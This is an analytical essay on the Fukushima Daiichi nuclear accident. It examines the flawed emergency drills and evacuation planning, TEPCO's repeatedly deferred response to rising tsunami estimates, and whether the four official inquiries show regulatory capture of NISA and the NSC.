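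The National Diet of Japan's commission, NAIIC, blames the NSC for the failure of this attempt. NAIIC says the NSC feared that residents who had heard for years that nuclear power was safe would ask why they now needed more protection. It also worried that this might strengthen opposition to a programme to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The NSC therefore did not adopt the substance of the new standards, and was still revising the guidelines when the accident happened.

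Documents that the NSC released in March 2012 show that NISA had pressed it to stop. From April 2006 the agency argued that the change would cause public confusion and anxiety. Kenkichi Hirose, NISA's director-general, asked NSC members over lunch that May why they wanted to "wake a sleeping child", now that people had calmed down after Tokaimura. Hirose also welcomed the IAEA's reviewers a year later.

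The two accounts are compatible, since the NSC had formal responsibility and NISA shared its fear of alarming the public. Neither traces the objection to a power company. The companies certainly benefited from the silence, but this serious regulatory failure did not involve the industry pressure that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

In March 2011 the government improvised the evacuation. At 21:23 on the first evening it ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave. It extended the order to 10 kilometres at 05:44 the next morning and to 20 kilometres later that day. An inner zone would probably have got the nearest residents out a few hours earlier, but most of them left before the worst releases anyway. Planning beyond 10 kilometres might have mattered more, because hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres had trouble finding vehicles and places to take their patients. NAIIC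 counts 60 patients who died that month from complications of the evacuation. Comparing the Japanese guideline with the IAEA's draft would have shown that these zones were missing, and a call to any hospital 15 kilometres from the plant would have shown how unprepared it was to move its patients.

### A drill that ended with a repair

Fukushima Prefecture and the towns around TEPCO's two plants there had been holding nuclear emergency drills for years. Matsumoto, in *Perception, Participation, and Effect of Nuclear Emergency Response Drills* (2016), studied these drills in Naraha and Tomioka, two towns within about 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi. The twentieth drill took place on 25 and 26 November 2010, less than four months before the accident, and simulated a loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi.

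In the scenario, trouble with a generator at Unit 5 cut off the plant's outside power and the reactor shut down automatically, which counted as an Article 10 event. The next day the reactor lost its cooling, which met the conditions of Article 15. Then workers restored an emergency diesel generator and the crisis was over.

The planners had imagined much of the right sequence, but they left out anything that would prevent a repair. In their scenario, no earthquake had blocked the roads, no water had reached the switchgear, and no other reactor needed help at the same time. The drill ended with power restored, as the NSC's 1990 guideline had assumed every blackout would. An observer could have challenged that assumption simply by asking what the participants would do if the generator did not start, and keeping the exercise running until they had an answer.

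The national government ran its own large drills every year. NAIIC found that they too assumed neither a severe accident nor a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster, and that as their scope expanded they "lost substance" and became a matter of appearances. The commission does not explain why, but the prefecture's 2007 drill suggests a reason. It involved about 2,100 people and covered fishing boats, fire brigades, kindergartens and the distribution of iodine tablets. With so many organisations waiting their turn, a failure at one step would have disrupted the timetable for the rest, so the organisers had a strong interest in making sure nothing failed.

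Few residents took part in the emergency drills. Only some of Naraha's 18 districts and Tomioka's 27 were included in a given year. The plan for one Naraha district listed 60 participants in 2001 and 25 in 2003, while the figure for each participating district in Tomioka fell from 27 to between 10 and 15. From 2012 onwards, Matsumoto's team interviewed 115 people from the two towns, many of whom called the drills ceremonial or said that they followed the manual too closely. The drills took place on weekdays, when most people were at work, and some residents went along for a helicopter ride. One man from Tomioka recalled that the plan called for 160 to 200 buses, or at least 100, but the local bus company had four in the town.

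The interviewees volunteered to talk after losing their homes to an accident for which the drills had not prepared them, so some of their scorn may be hindsight. But the scenario and the lists of participants date from before 2011, and anyone could have counted the buses at the time.

The drills had some effect. Fukushima Prefecture drew on them when it ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave on the first evening, half an hour before the government's order. An effect among residents is harder to find. In Naraha, 52 per cent of evacuees decided to leave because of information from the prefecture or the town, and 78 per cent left with their families. Matsumoto found only slight differences between districts that had held drills and those that had not, but the survey did not separate participants from their neighbours, so it could easily have missed a benefit to the few who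 took part. In NAIIC's much larger survey of evacuees, fewer than 15 per cent said they had received any evacuation training for a nuclear accident.

TEPCO's preparations inside the plant had similar gaps. In its severe-accident manual, the company assumed that operators could still read their instruments. It had no manual or training for running Unit 1's isolation condenser, a system that cools the reactor without pumps, after a loss of battery power. An examiner could have discovered both gaps by switching off the panels in a training simulator and asking the shift crew to cool the reactor.

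The earthquake of July 2007 should have changed the drill scenarios, since it struck a nuclear plant and the surrounding towns at once. According to NAIIC, NISA continued to treat such a combined disaster as unlikely and gave only passive advice on drills for one. Fukushima Prefecture's plan also assumed that an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident would not coincide. When they did in March 2011, only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked. The mobile monitors needed the telephone network and were unusable until 15 March, and a monitoring vehicle had no fuel. A drill held with the telephones switched off would at least have revealed that the mobile monitors depended on the network.

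NISA's successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), later started to grade the companies' drills. Plants had no comparable way to fail the earlier drills. The Japan Times (2018) reports that the NRA scored drills from the year to March 2018 on nine criteria and considered information sharing the most important. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant received the lowest rating, and an NRA member called the company's poor result "unforgivable".

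### The off-site centre and the missing cable

The off-site centre for Fukushima Daiichi was in the town of Okuma, about 5 kilometres from the plant. Under the emergency plan, TEPCO's managers at the plant would report to NISA through the centre, and officials there would advise on evacuation and coordinate the ministries, the prefecture and the towns.

The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications. Some of the officials who should have gathered there could not get through, and on 15 March the staff left for Fukushima City because of rising radiation. News of conditions at the plant therefore reached the prime minister's office late or not at all. NAIIC thinks this contributed to the distrust of TEPCO that led Prime Minister Naoto Kan to fly to the plant and question its managers himself.

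A building intended for use in a nuclear accident had no filters to keep radioactive particles out. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which audits other parts of the government, examined nuclear emergency arrangements and recommended action on the problem in February 2009. NISA had still not fitted filters by the time of the Fukushima accident. The auditors had the competence and independence to identify and report the problem, but no power to make NISA pay for the filters.

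The centre was also part of the route for reactor data. Measurements from the plant were supposed to go to a government computer system that predicted how much radioactive material would escape. A second system, SPEEDI, used those predictions to forecast where the material would go. After the 2007 earthquake, TEPCO connected each plant directly to the government's network. It had previously sent the data through its Tokyo headquarters, where one failure could have cut off data from all its plants.

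*Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the government Investigation Committee's final report, describes how TEPCO installed part of this link in November 2010. Workers put a small relay device in the wrong place in the government inspectors' room at the plant, and the cable was too short to reach its backup battery. They left the battery unconnected and did not come back to finish the job. JNES knew about the problem at once but never checked whether TEPCO had fixed it. On 11 March the device lost power at 14:47, a minute after the earthquake.

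Even with a longer cable, the system would still have failed, because the battery might have lasted only about two hours, the building had no emergency generator, and the government's own line failed within two hours. But NISA's inspectors used the room where the device was, and one of them could have found the fault in a minute by unplugging the device from the mains.

Without data from the reactors, SPEEDI's operators ran it every hour on an assumed release of one unit of radioactivity. The results showed where the wind would carry the material, but not how large a dose anyone would receive. NAIIC considers SPEEDI too unreliable without reactor data for drawing evacuation zones. The Investigation Committee's chapter finds that the results were still useful for choosing which direction people should go. Both judgments can be right, because a wind forecast can help officials choose an evacuation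 route even if it is too unreliable for setting a zone's boundary. The organisations that received the results thought the figures were meaningless without actual doses, so none of them used the results to plan an evacuation. Officials had used SPEEDI in the annual drills but had not learned from them what to do when the data stopped.

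## 2002 to March 2011: The tsunami warnings and how action was put off

The emergency drills around Fukushima Daiichi did not include a tsunami, although TEPCO had been estimating possible tsunami heights since it first applied to build the plant. Its estimates rose from about 3 metres in 1966 to 15.7 metres in 2008, but by March 2011 it had prepared the plant only for a wave of about 6 metres.

### The original design height

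Between 1966 and 1972, TEPCO applied for permission to build the six reactors. Engineers could not yet routinely simulate tsunamis by computer, so the company used the highest water level measured at the port of Onahama after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. That level was 3.122 metres above the port's reference level, from which TEPCO also measures heights at the plant.

The builders levelled the strip nearest the sea at 4 metres and put the emergency seawater pumps there, which carry the reactors' heat out to sea after a shutdown. The main buildings stood further back, at 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6. A wave that covered the pump motors would stop this cooling, and one that reached the buildings would cut off the electricity as well. In *TEPCO and its governance*, which draws heavily on court records, Okuyama describes the two levels as cliff edges because the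 danger jumps as soon as the water passes them.

In 1993 a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri in northern Japan, and the government told the power companies to reassess their plants. In March 1994 TEPCO estimated a tsunami height of 3.5 metres at Fukushima Daiichi and concluded that the plant needed no new protection. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the ministry's advisers discussed this assessment at a closed meeting in June, and TEPCO learned by word of mouth that they had approved it. TEPCO had also looked at the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869, and concluded from a 1990 paper that it had been no higher than a better-documented tsunami in 1611.

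### The civil engineers' method

In 1997 seven government bodies advised coastal authorities to stop relying only on past tsunamis. They advised the authorities to also estimate the tsunami that the largest earthquake considered possible would cause, and to prepare for whichever was higher. The power companies began joint research on how to apply this to nuclear plants. In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional association, set up a subcommittee to turn the research into a standard method.

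No regulator had asked for the subcommittee. It grew out of the industry's own research programme, according to the interim report of the government's Investigation Committee, which Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published in December 2011. The subcommittee's members were academics, power company staff and researchers from the industry's institute. Staff from the institute, TEPCO and other companies prepared the papers for its meetings.

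The outcome was the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Engineers who use it follow three steps:

1. They choose past tsunamis with reliable records of how high the water rose, and build a computer model of an earthquake that reproduces those heights.
2. They change the earthquake's position, direction and other properties within reasonable limits, and simulate the wave each time.
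3. They take the version that produces the highest water at the plant and add the tide.

The calculated heights were on average about twice those of the largest past tsunamis, and higher than about 98 per cent of them. TEPCO also points out that the IAEA later cited the method as an example that met its standards. But the method's first step excludes any large tsunami without a reliable record of its height, and the Investigation Committee found no warning about this in the published method.

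In July 2000 Nobuo Shuto, the tsunami expert who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether the method was supposed to guarantee that no important equipment would flood, or whether plants should also prepare for a wave higher than the calculated one. The companies' side chose the guarantee. It said that planning for a wave that exceeded the design was hard because a nuclear plant must never release radioactivity. That November it proposed adding no safety margin to the calculated heights. Shuto accepted this for the time being but wanted to be able to change it later.

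One of the institute's staff later told investigators that planning for a higher wave would have made the calculated height less important and raised the question of how much to spend on something that would not happen. The same reasoning had kept long blackouts out of the 1990 guideline.

NISA knew the method had limits. In January 2002 TEPCO and others told NISA's engineers that the result was a maximum for construction purposes, and that a higher wave could not be scientifically ruled out. In March TEPCO reported a new tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi and raised some of the pump motors. NISA gave TEPCO no particular instructions.

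The National Diet of Japan's commission, NAIIC, called the companies' involvement improper and criticised NISA for accepting the method without examining it. The second criticism is stronger. Companies often pay for technical standards, and serious tsunami researchers worked on this one. But NISA did no assessment of its own, so a private association's method became the rule in practice. Shuto later sat on the panel of outside experts that reviewed TEPCO's accident report, which defended the method.

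### An earthquake anywhere along the trench

At the end of July 2002, five months after the method appeared, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which the government had created after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, published an assessment of the Japan Trench. The trench lies off the Pacific coast, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. Three "tsunami earthquakes", which produce far larger waves than their shaking would suggest, had struck along it in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The headquarters concluded that another could happen anywhere between Sanriku in the north and the Boso peninsula near Tokyo, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one.

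Three such earthquakes in about 400 years means one every 133 years on average, which gives about a 20 per cent chance of another somewhere along the trench in any 30-year period. If a quarter of them happened off Fukushima, the chance there would be between 5 and 6 per cent.

The civil engineers' method could not deal directly with an earthquake that had never happened in that place. The subcommittee therefore included it in a separate study of tsunami probabilities, as one of several possibilities. The researchers asked experts how likely each was, and gave the seismologists' answers four times the weight of the others. The research was reasonable, but it did not change the tsunami height that any plant had to prepare for. NISA did not systematically review new findings about tsunamis between 2002 and 2006, although there were many.

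### The flooding study of 2006

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant in India. In January 2006 NISA and JNES set up a study group on flooding, and the power companies attended as observers. The group assumed that water stood one metre above the ground around the buildings and did not drain away. The water would enter through doors and other openings, submerge the electrical equipment and cut off the power.

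According to an August 2006 paper quoted in The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), a 14-metre tsunami could disable power equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. That height is one metre above the ground at Units 5 and 6. At Units 1 to 4, where the ground is lower, an 11-metre tsunami would have been enough.

TEPCO (2012) objects that engineers had always known what water would do inside a building, and that the group did not consider how likely such a wave was. Both points are fair, but the study meant that from then on NISA and TEPCO both knew what would happen if water reached the buildings.

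In October 2006 NISA warned the companies orally. It still accepted the civil engineers' method, but said that a higher wave could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. It said the companies should consider specific measures for plants with little margin and inform their top managers. According to TEPCO, NISA did not mention flooded buildings, and the message went no higher than the head of TEPCO's nuclear division.

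The companies replied in April 2007 that they would use the same method and look into making pump motors watertight. NISA asked for nothing more. NAIIC found that NISA had neither published its evaluations and instructions nor kept records of them, so no outsider could have known about the exchange.

### A new guideline and a missing deadline

The NSC issued its new earthquake guideline on 19 September 2006, after more than five years of work. The committee that drafted it included several seismologists but no tsunami specialist. A working group discussed tsunamis at two meetings in early 2003. One member said that if tsunamis really mattered, the NSC should write a guideline about them. The group's leader did not want to go that far, and the group did not return to the subject.

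The final text has a single provision on tsunamis, which required a plant to remain safe in any tsunami that was "extremely rare" but still reasonable to expect during the plant's working life. For earthquakes, designers had to consider faults that had moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years, but the guideline set no such period for tsunamis. Some of the people involved assumed that the same period applied, while the engineers who ran the simulations used written records that went back only a few hundred years.

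The next day NISA ordered the backcheck. Its instructions on tsunamis closely followed the civil engineers' method, but it also told the companies to take account of the latest knowledge. TEPCO was due to submit its final report on Fukushima Daiichi in June 2009.

The earthquake of July 2007 shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa much harder than the plant's designers had allowed for, and TEPCO and NISA then focused on shaking. TEPCO submitted an interim report on Fukushima Daiichi Unit 5 in March 2008 and left tsunamis for the final report. In December 2008 it postponed the final report without setting a new date.

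NAIIC found that TEPCO had internally moved the report's deadline to January 2016. TEPCO similarly says that in December 2010 it planned to finish between financial year 2011 and about financial year 2015, but considered the schedule too uncertain to announce. The public therefore knew that the report was late, but not that it might be more than six years late.

TEPCO blames the delay on the new surveys that NISA required after the 2007 earthquake, a shortage of specialist engineers when every company was doing the same work, and slow government reviews. This is partly true, since NISA did not finish reviewing the Unit 5 interim report until July 2009, and the NSC took until November. But these problems mostly concerned shaking and geology, so they do not explain why TEPCO could not have submitted its tsunami assessment separately or why NISA did not ask for it.

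### 15.7 metres

NISA's instruction to use the latest knowledge forced TEPCO's civil engineers to decide whether to adopt the 2002 assessment of the trench. By about December 2007 they had decided to do so. In February 2008 an outside expert told them that nobody could rule out a large earthquake off Fukushima and that they should allow for one.

A TEPCO subsidiary then took the computer model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima and calculated that the tsunami would reach 9.3 metres near Unit 2, 10.2 metres near Unit 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The 15.7-metre figure, the best known of the three, applied only to the southern end, but water coming over that edge could have spread across the 10-metre-high ground towards the buildings.

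Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, heard the figures on about 10 June 2008 and asked for more information. On 31 July his staff told him that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Some managers also worried that it would protect the plant but harm the villages next to it.

Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how to treat the 2002 assessment. TEPCO would build protection if the study showed it was needed. Until then, the company would carry out the backcheck with the old method and ask academics on the society's committee to accept this plan. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, learned of the decision by August and did not change it.

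Muto and Masao Yoshida, who then headed the department in charge of nuclear facilities and later ran the plant during the accident, told investigators that they had not believed such a wave would come. The headquarters had not said where off Fukushima the earthquake would strike or how large it would be, and TEPCO's staff had simply taken an earthquake from elsewhere and assumed it would strike in the worst place. The two men saw the study as a precaution.

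The civil engineers disagreed. Makoto Takao, who had worked on the proposal, testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting. His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because nobody had found a technical reason to reject the assessment. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, described the decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, Yoshida's deputy, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure had made him uncomfortable, but admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for opposing it.

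Some of this testimony dates from 2018, when the witnesses knew what had happened and their former superiors were on trial. Even so, it is more convincing than a general complaint about TEPCO's culture, because it matches the group's proposals and emails from the time.

The seawall would not have been ready by March 2011 even if Muto had approved it that day, but other measures were faster and cheaper. A document for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president had listed better waterproofing for buildings, tighter seals on doors and spare motors for the pumps. Okuyama puts the cost of such work between tens of millions and billions of yen, and another company finished waterproofing its buildings in 2009. TEPCO's managers discussed the seawall, the most expensive option, and postponed the cheaper measures along with it.

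### The Jogan tsunami

Researchers had meanwhile learned more about the tsunami of 869. They dug in the coastal plains for sand it had left, then tested which earthquakes could have caused a tsunami that carried sand that far inland. In October 2008 Kenji Satake of the University of Tokyo gave TEPCO a draft paper with two suitable models of the earthquake. TEPCO used them to calculate a tsunami height of 8.6 to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, below the main buildings but well above the pumps. Yoshida did not believe this estimate either, and added it to the questions for the civil engineers' society.

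In December another expert told TEPCO that it could act on the headquarters' assessment or ignore it, but that it would need positive evidence to ignore it. He suggested looking along the Fukushima coast for sand left by old tsunamis.

A NISA examiner asked TEPCO for an explanation in the summer of 2009, after a member of the agency's expert panel said that the company's interim report should consider the Jogan earthquake and tsunami. Yoshida told his staff not to give NISA the calculated heights unless it explicitly asked for them. At the first meeting, on about 28 August, the staff described TEPCO's plans and gave only the heights of 5 to 6 metres from the old method. The examiner then asked for the Jogan figures, and on about 7 September TEPCO reported 8.6 to 8.9 metres. TEPCO (2011) also dates its explanation to August and September.

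The examiner understood that a wave this high would flood the pump motors and that the reactors would lose their cooling. He and his section head encouraged TEPCO to consider protection and submit its final backcheck report. But they did not think the danger was urgent, did not put the request in writing and did not tell their superiors. TEPCO took their reaction as approval of its plans.

In March 2010 one of those superiors, Yoshinori Moriyama, asked about tsunamis himself. His staff told him that even simple calculations put the Jogan wave above the level of the site and that TEPCO would probably need a seawall. Moriyama did not ask how high the wave was or take the matter to the expert panel. He later admitted to investigators that he had not been alert enough to the danger.

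TEPCO had by then searched for sand left by past tsunamis. It found some about 10 kilometres north of the plant but none to the south. When the company presented these results in May 2010, NISA pointed out that a lack of sand did not prove that no tsunami had come, but it again asked for no action.

### Four days before the earthquake

In February 2011 NISA learned that the earthquake headquarters would probably publish a new assessment in April that included recent findings about the Jogan earthquake. Officials realised that people would then ask whether the Fukushima plants were safe, and they called TEPCO in for a meeting.

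TEPCO first spoke to the education ministry, which provided the headquarters' staff. On 3 March it asked officials to change the draft because readers might think that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. A revised draft of 8 March added a sentence saying there was not enough data to tell. That sentence may have been scientifically defensible, but a company with a large financial interest had privately asked for a change, and the public had no way of knowing this.

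On 7 March 2011 TEPCO gave NISA its 2008 calculations, including the estimated tsunami height of 15.7 metres. It also reported a height of up to 13.6 metres for a model of the 1677 earthquake. The society's study was due to end in October 2012, and TEPCO said it could not finish any construction by then.

The NISA officials warned they might issue instructions after the new assessment came out. The examiner said it would look very bad if the final backcheck report arrived only after the society had revised its method, and asked TEPCO to hurry. The officials set no deadline and demanded no construction work. They had not told their superiors about the meeting when the earthquake struck on 11 March.

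| Date of estimate | Basis | Highest water level at Fukushima Daiichi | Compared with the 10 m ground at Units 1 to 4 | When the regulator learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide level after the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 m | 6.9 m below | With the application |
| 1994 | Review of past tsunamis | 3.5 m | 6.5 m below | March 1994 |
| March 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | 4.3 m below | March 2002 |
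| Spring 2008 | 2002 trench assessment, with the 1896 earthquake model | 15.7 m | 5.7 m above | 7 March 2011 |
| Late 2008 | Draft paper on the Jogan tsunami | 9.2 m | 0.8 m below | September 2009 (as 8.9 m) |
| February 2009 | Civil engineers' method, with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | 3.9 m below | August 2009 (as 5 to 6 m) |
| Reported March 2011 | 2002 trench assessment, with the 1677 earthquake model | 13.6 m | 3.6 m above | 7 March 2011 |
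| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 14 m | about 4 m above | |

### How likely was such a wave?

A height alone does not tell a company how much to spend, because a very high wave may also be very rare. TEPCO had estimates of this as well. Engineers usually give them as an annual chance of exceedance, the probability that at least one wave in a given year will be higher than a certain level. If this chance is p and stays the same every year, the chance of at least one such wave in 40 years, a typical working life for a reactor, is:

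1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰

The part in brackets is the chance of a year without a flood. Raising it to the 40th power gives the chance of 40 years without one, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one flood.

In December 2004 TEPCO put the yearly chance of a wave above the 10-metre ground level at slightly less than one in 100,000, which is about one in 2,500 over 40 years. According to Okuyama, its engineers may have known by the end of 2010 of a yearly estimate slightly below one in 10,000, which is about one in 250 over 40 years. The roughly tenfold difference came from what the engineers assumed about earthquakes.

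Such an estimate combines several models, and each counts according to how far the experts believe it. Imagine that they give 90 per cent of the weight to a model in which a wave above 10 metres comes once in 100,000 years. The other 10 per cent goes to one in which it comes once in 1,000 years. The combined yearly chance is:

(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.001) = 0.000109

That is nearly eleven times the figure from the favoured model alone, and gives about 0.4 per cent over 40 years. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the model that most of the experts doubt, so a company that leaves this model out until those experts are convinced ignores most of the risk.

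The lower cliff edge was a more immediate problem. In 2008 TEPCO's curve put the chance of a wave above the design height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres at about one in 1,000 per year, or 3.9 per cent over 40 years. This was ten times the chance in the TEPCO risk assessment that the government's investigators cited in 2012. Researchers suggested in 2010 that tsunamis like Jogan returned every 450 to 800 years, which would make the chance of one within 40 years between 5 and 9 per cent. TEPCO calculated that such a tsunami would flood the pumps.

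TEPCO gave the public much smaller numbers. In 2002 and 2004 it reported that the containment of Units 1 to 4 would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years, but its calculations left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Okuyama argues that a wave higher than the ground at the reactors would almost certainly have damaged the core and the containment, in which case the true risk was thousands of times higher.

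TEPCO replies that the method for assessing tsunami probabilities was still under development, and describes its published 2006 calculation for the Fukushima plants as a test of whether the method could be applied. The numbers were rough, but NAIIC objects that TEPCO used probability when it made a tsunami look unlikely and called it too uncertain when it indicated a need for protection.

### Research as a reason to wait

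A company can ask for more research without delaying protection if it installs temporary measures and improves them when the results arrive. TEPCO instead made protection depend on the results. Meanwhile, it kept using the old tsunami height, so it faced no penalty under the rules for waiting.

This stopped work inside the company too. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan for a tsunami. The manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment asked Sakai how he could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with no agreed water level. Sakai conceded the point. Muto had referred the question to the society, so Sakai's group could no longer settle the level alone.

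TEPCO created a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010, but mostly as a mental exercise in case the society's answer was unwelcome. The group discussed watertight motors, a building for the pumps and a seawall. Nobody told the new deputy head of the nuclear division that the group existed.

In December 2010 the society's subcommittee favoured using the 1677 earthquake as a model for the sea off Fukushima, the same model that had produced the 13.6-metre estimate. Kaneto's prediction was turning out to be right. TEPCO nevertheless kept to its plan and intended to finish any necessary construction before submitting the final backcheck report. NISA's panel would then have examined the tsunami danger only after TEPCO had dealt with it.

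### The case that the science was unsettled

TEPCO's managers had stronger arguments for delay than it may seem in hindsight. There was no record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The government's Central Disaster Prevention Council, which decides which disasters the country should prepare for, considered the 2002 assessment in 2006 and left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its plans because nobody had shown that they recurred. It also left out the Jogan earthquake. None of the tsunami heights estimated in Fukushima Prefecture's 2007 study exceeded TEPCO's estimate. Satake's paper called for more surveys to establish how far south the Jogan fault extended, and when TEPCO explained its plan to the academics in October 2008, they raised no particular objection.

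The 2011 earthquake was also far larger than the ones in these calculations. The 15.7-metre estimate came close to the actual flood height partly by luck, and it does not show that TEPCO had predicted the event.

These arguments justify doubt about the exact height but are weaker reasons for keeping the old one. The disaster council was setting priorities for towns and coasts, so it could reasonably start with the earthquakes most likely to happen soon. A nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events, and this was explicit in the 2006 guideline. TEPCO also demanded more evidence for the new assessments than for its own assumption that the sea off Fukushima was safer than the rest of the trench. That assumption depended on about 400 years of records, too short a period to reliably include an earthquake that might come once in 500 or 1,000 years.

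The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that TEPCO and NISA might conceivably have foreseen a massive tsunami if they had followed international best practice. But TEPCO did not need to predict the tsunami to make doors watertight, because the 2006 flooding study had already shown how water would get in, whether the wave was 11 metres high or 15.

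## 2011 to 2012: What the investigations found, and whether it was capture

By the end of July 2012, four Japanese inquiries had reported on the accident. They agreed that the plant had been badly prepared, and all except TEPCO's own inquiry concluded that the accident could have been prevented. They differed more over the regulators, and only NAIIC, the Diet's commission, explained the regulators' conduct as regulatory capture.

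### How the Diet's commission worked

Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set up the first inquiry on 24 May 2011. According to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four inquiries, the opposition had little trust in this inquiry. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had promoted nuclear power during its decades in government, feared that Kan's party would use the inquiry to blame it. Others in the Diet objected that the government would be investigating its own conduct. In August the opposition parties submitted a bill for a separate commission, and both houses later passed it unanimously.

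The law took effect on 30 October 2011 and gave NAIIC about six months. NAIIC was the first independent commission the Diet had created. The presiding officers of the two houses appointed Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, as chairman, along with nine other members. They included a seismologist, a former prosecutor, a former ambassador and the head of the business association in Okuma, one of the towns that hosted the plant. NAIIC answered to the Diet rather than to the government it was investigating, and submitted its report to the presiding officers on 5 July 2012.

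NAIIC had the right to demand documents and could ask a joint council of both houses to use the Diet's own powers of investigation. According to its full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), it used its right to demand documents for 13 items and never needed to ask the council, because every witness it wanted agreed to cooperate. It also made more than 2,000 ordinary requests for material.

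NISA was one of the bodies that had to be forced to provide evidence. In the National Diet of Japan's English summary, NAIIC complains that the agency did not respond to several requests for evidence about the "composition" on long blackouts until the commission used its legal right to demand it. The summary wrongly says that NISA had asked for the composition. The Japanese report correctly names the NSC, and NAIIC (2012) warned on its website that the Japanese text prevails wherever the two versions differ.

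The commission held more than 900 hours of interviews and hearings with 1,167 people. The Japanese figure for the number of people is cumulative, so it may count some of them more than once. Thirty-eight witnesses, most of whom held responsible posts at the time of the accident, testified at 19 public meetings. The commission broadcast all but the first meeting online, with English interpretation, to about 800,000 viewers.

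Public questioning lets outsiders judge the witnesses, but it may also make the witnesses more guarded. Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the government's Investigation Committee, held its hearings in private for this reason. He may have been right, because officials and TEPCO staff told his committee how they had worked together to adjust the 1992 request on severe accidents. Their accounts are some of the best evidence of capture that any inquiry found.

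### What NAIIC meant by capture

In the English summary of its report, NAIIC gave two causes of capture. It wrote that "the lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". Elsewhere, it described a "cozy relationship" in which regulators and companies shared an interest in keeping existing reactors running and had decided that operations "will not be stopped".

These are different problems, and hiring good engineers would help with only one of them. Officials who lack expertise may not know what to demand of a company, and engineers could tell them. But officials who want the reactors to keep running may already know what to demand and prefer not to, in which case more engineers would just help the agency understand the risks it was ignoring.

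The Japanese report connects the two causes more carefully. TEPCO faced little market competition and knew more about its plants than anyone else. It used this advantage to press the regulators, through the industry federation FEPC, to postpone or soften new rules. Its close relationship with METI made this pressure effective. The regulators depended on the companies for information and also wanted to protect their own organisations. They ended up supporting the companies' wish to keep existing reactors running and to avoid any admission in court that an earlier safety decision had been wrong.

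NAIIC called the result a "reversal" of the positions of regulator and regulated. It said that safety supervision had collapsed and that the regulators had become the companies' *toriko*, or captives. At this point in the conclusions, NAIIC uses the economists' term, regulatory capture, only in a footnote, where it writes that capture "can also" explain the reversal. In the English summary, it is less cautious and describes the relationship as a typical example of capture.

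Some translators have made the claim sound even stronger. NAIIC's own English translation renders *toriko* as "captives", but others use "prisoners", and a news report, *TEPCO, NISA's dilly-dallying caused 'man-made disaster'*, used "slave". "Slave" suggests that the officials simply followed orders, whereas NAIIC described officials who also had their own reasons for going along with the companies.

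### What the other inquiries could see

As health minister in 1996, Kan had ordered an inquiry into his own ministry's part in a scandal over HIV-contaminated blood products, and he wanted something similar after Fukushima. The government's Investigation Committee interviewed nearly 800 people. It could not legally compel anyone to cooperate, although the cabinet had told everyone concerned not to refuse without a proper reason. According to a comparison by Gifu Prefecture, the committee's stated policy was to understand the accident, and it did not aim to hold anyone responsible.

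The committee (ICANPS) also considered creating a separate team to examine legal regulation. According to the *Introduction* to its final report, it decided that its three existing teams were already raising enough of the relevant issues.

The committee firmly blamed TEPCO but was gentler with the regulators, whose main weakness it seems to have seen as a lack of staff, knowledge and authority. It described a "myth of safety" among companies and officials, but *Lessons From Fukushima* criticises the committee for not explaining where the myth came from or discussing the close ties between agencies and utilities. The committee's conclusions deserve this criticism, but its account of events contains much of the detail needed to argue for capture, including the companies' part in wording the 1992 request.

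The third inquiry was private. Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the *Asahi Shimbun*, organised it through a new foundation that refused donations from anyone directly connected with the accident. He also decided against working with a university, because the power industry funded universities. Kurokawa led this Independent Investigation Commission at first, but resigned to chair NAIIC. The independent commission interviewed about 300 people and published its report in February 2012, before the others. TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or to supply documents, so the commission relied heavily on the government committee's interim report for the technical history.

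The private commission focused on how Japan came to see a serious accident as inconceivable. Since the 1950s, governments had promoted nuclear power as a "dream energy", emphasised its safety and avoided discussing specific risks, partly because such discussion would have made it harder to find towns willing to host reactors. The commission blamed a "nuclear village" of politicians, officials, companies and engineers. It also found that the regulators had far less money and technical knowledge than the utilities, and that nobody was clearly accountable for safety. Its account is as harsh on the regulators as NAIIC's, but it implies that officials already belonged to the same group as the companies, which therefore had no need to capture them.

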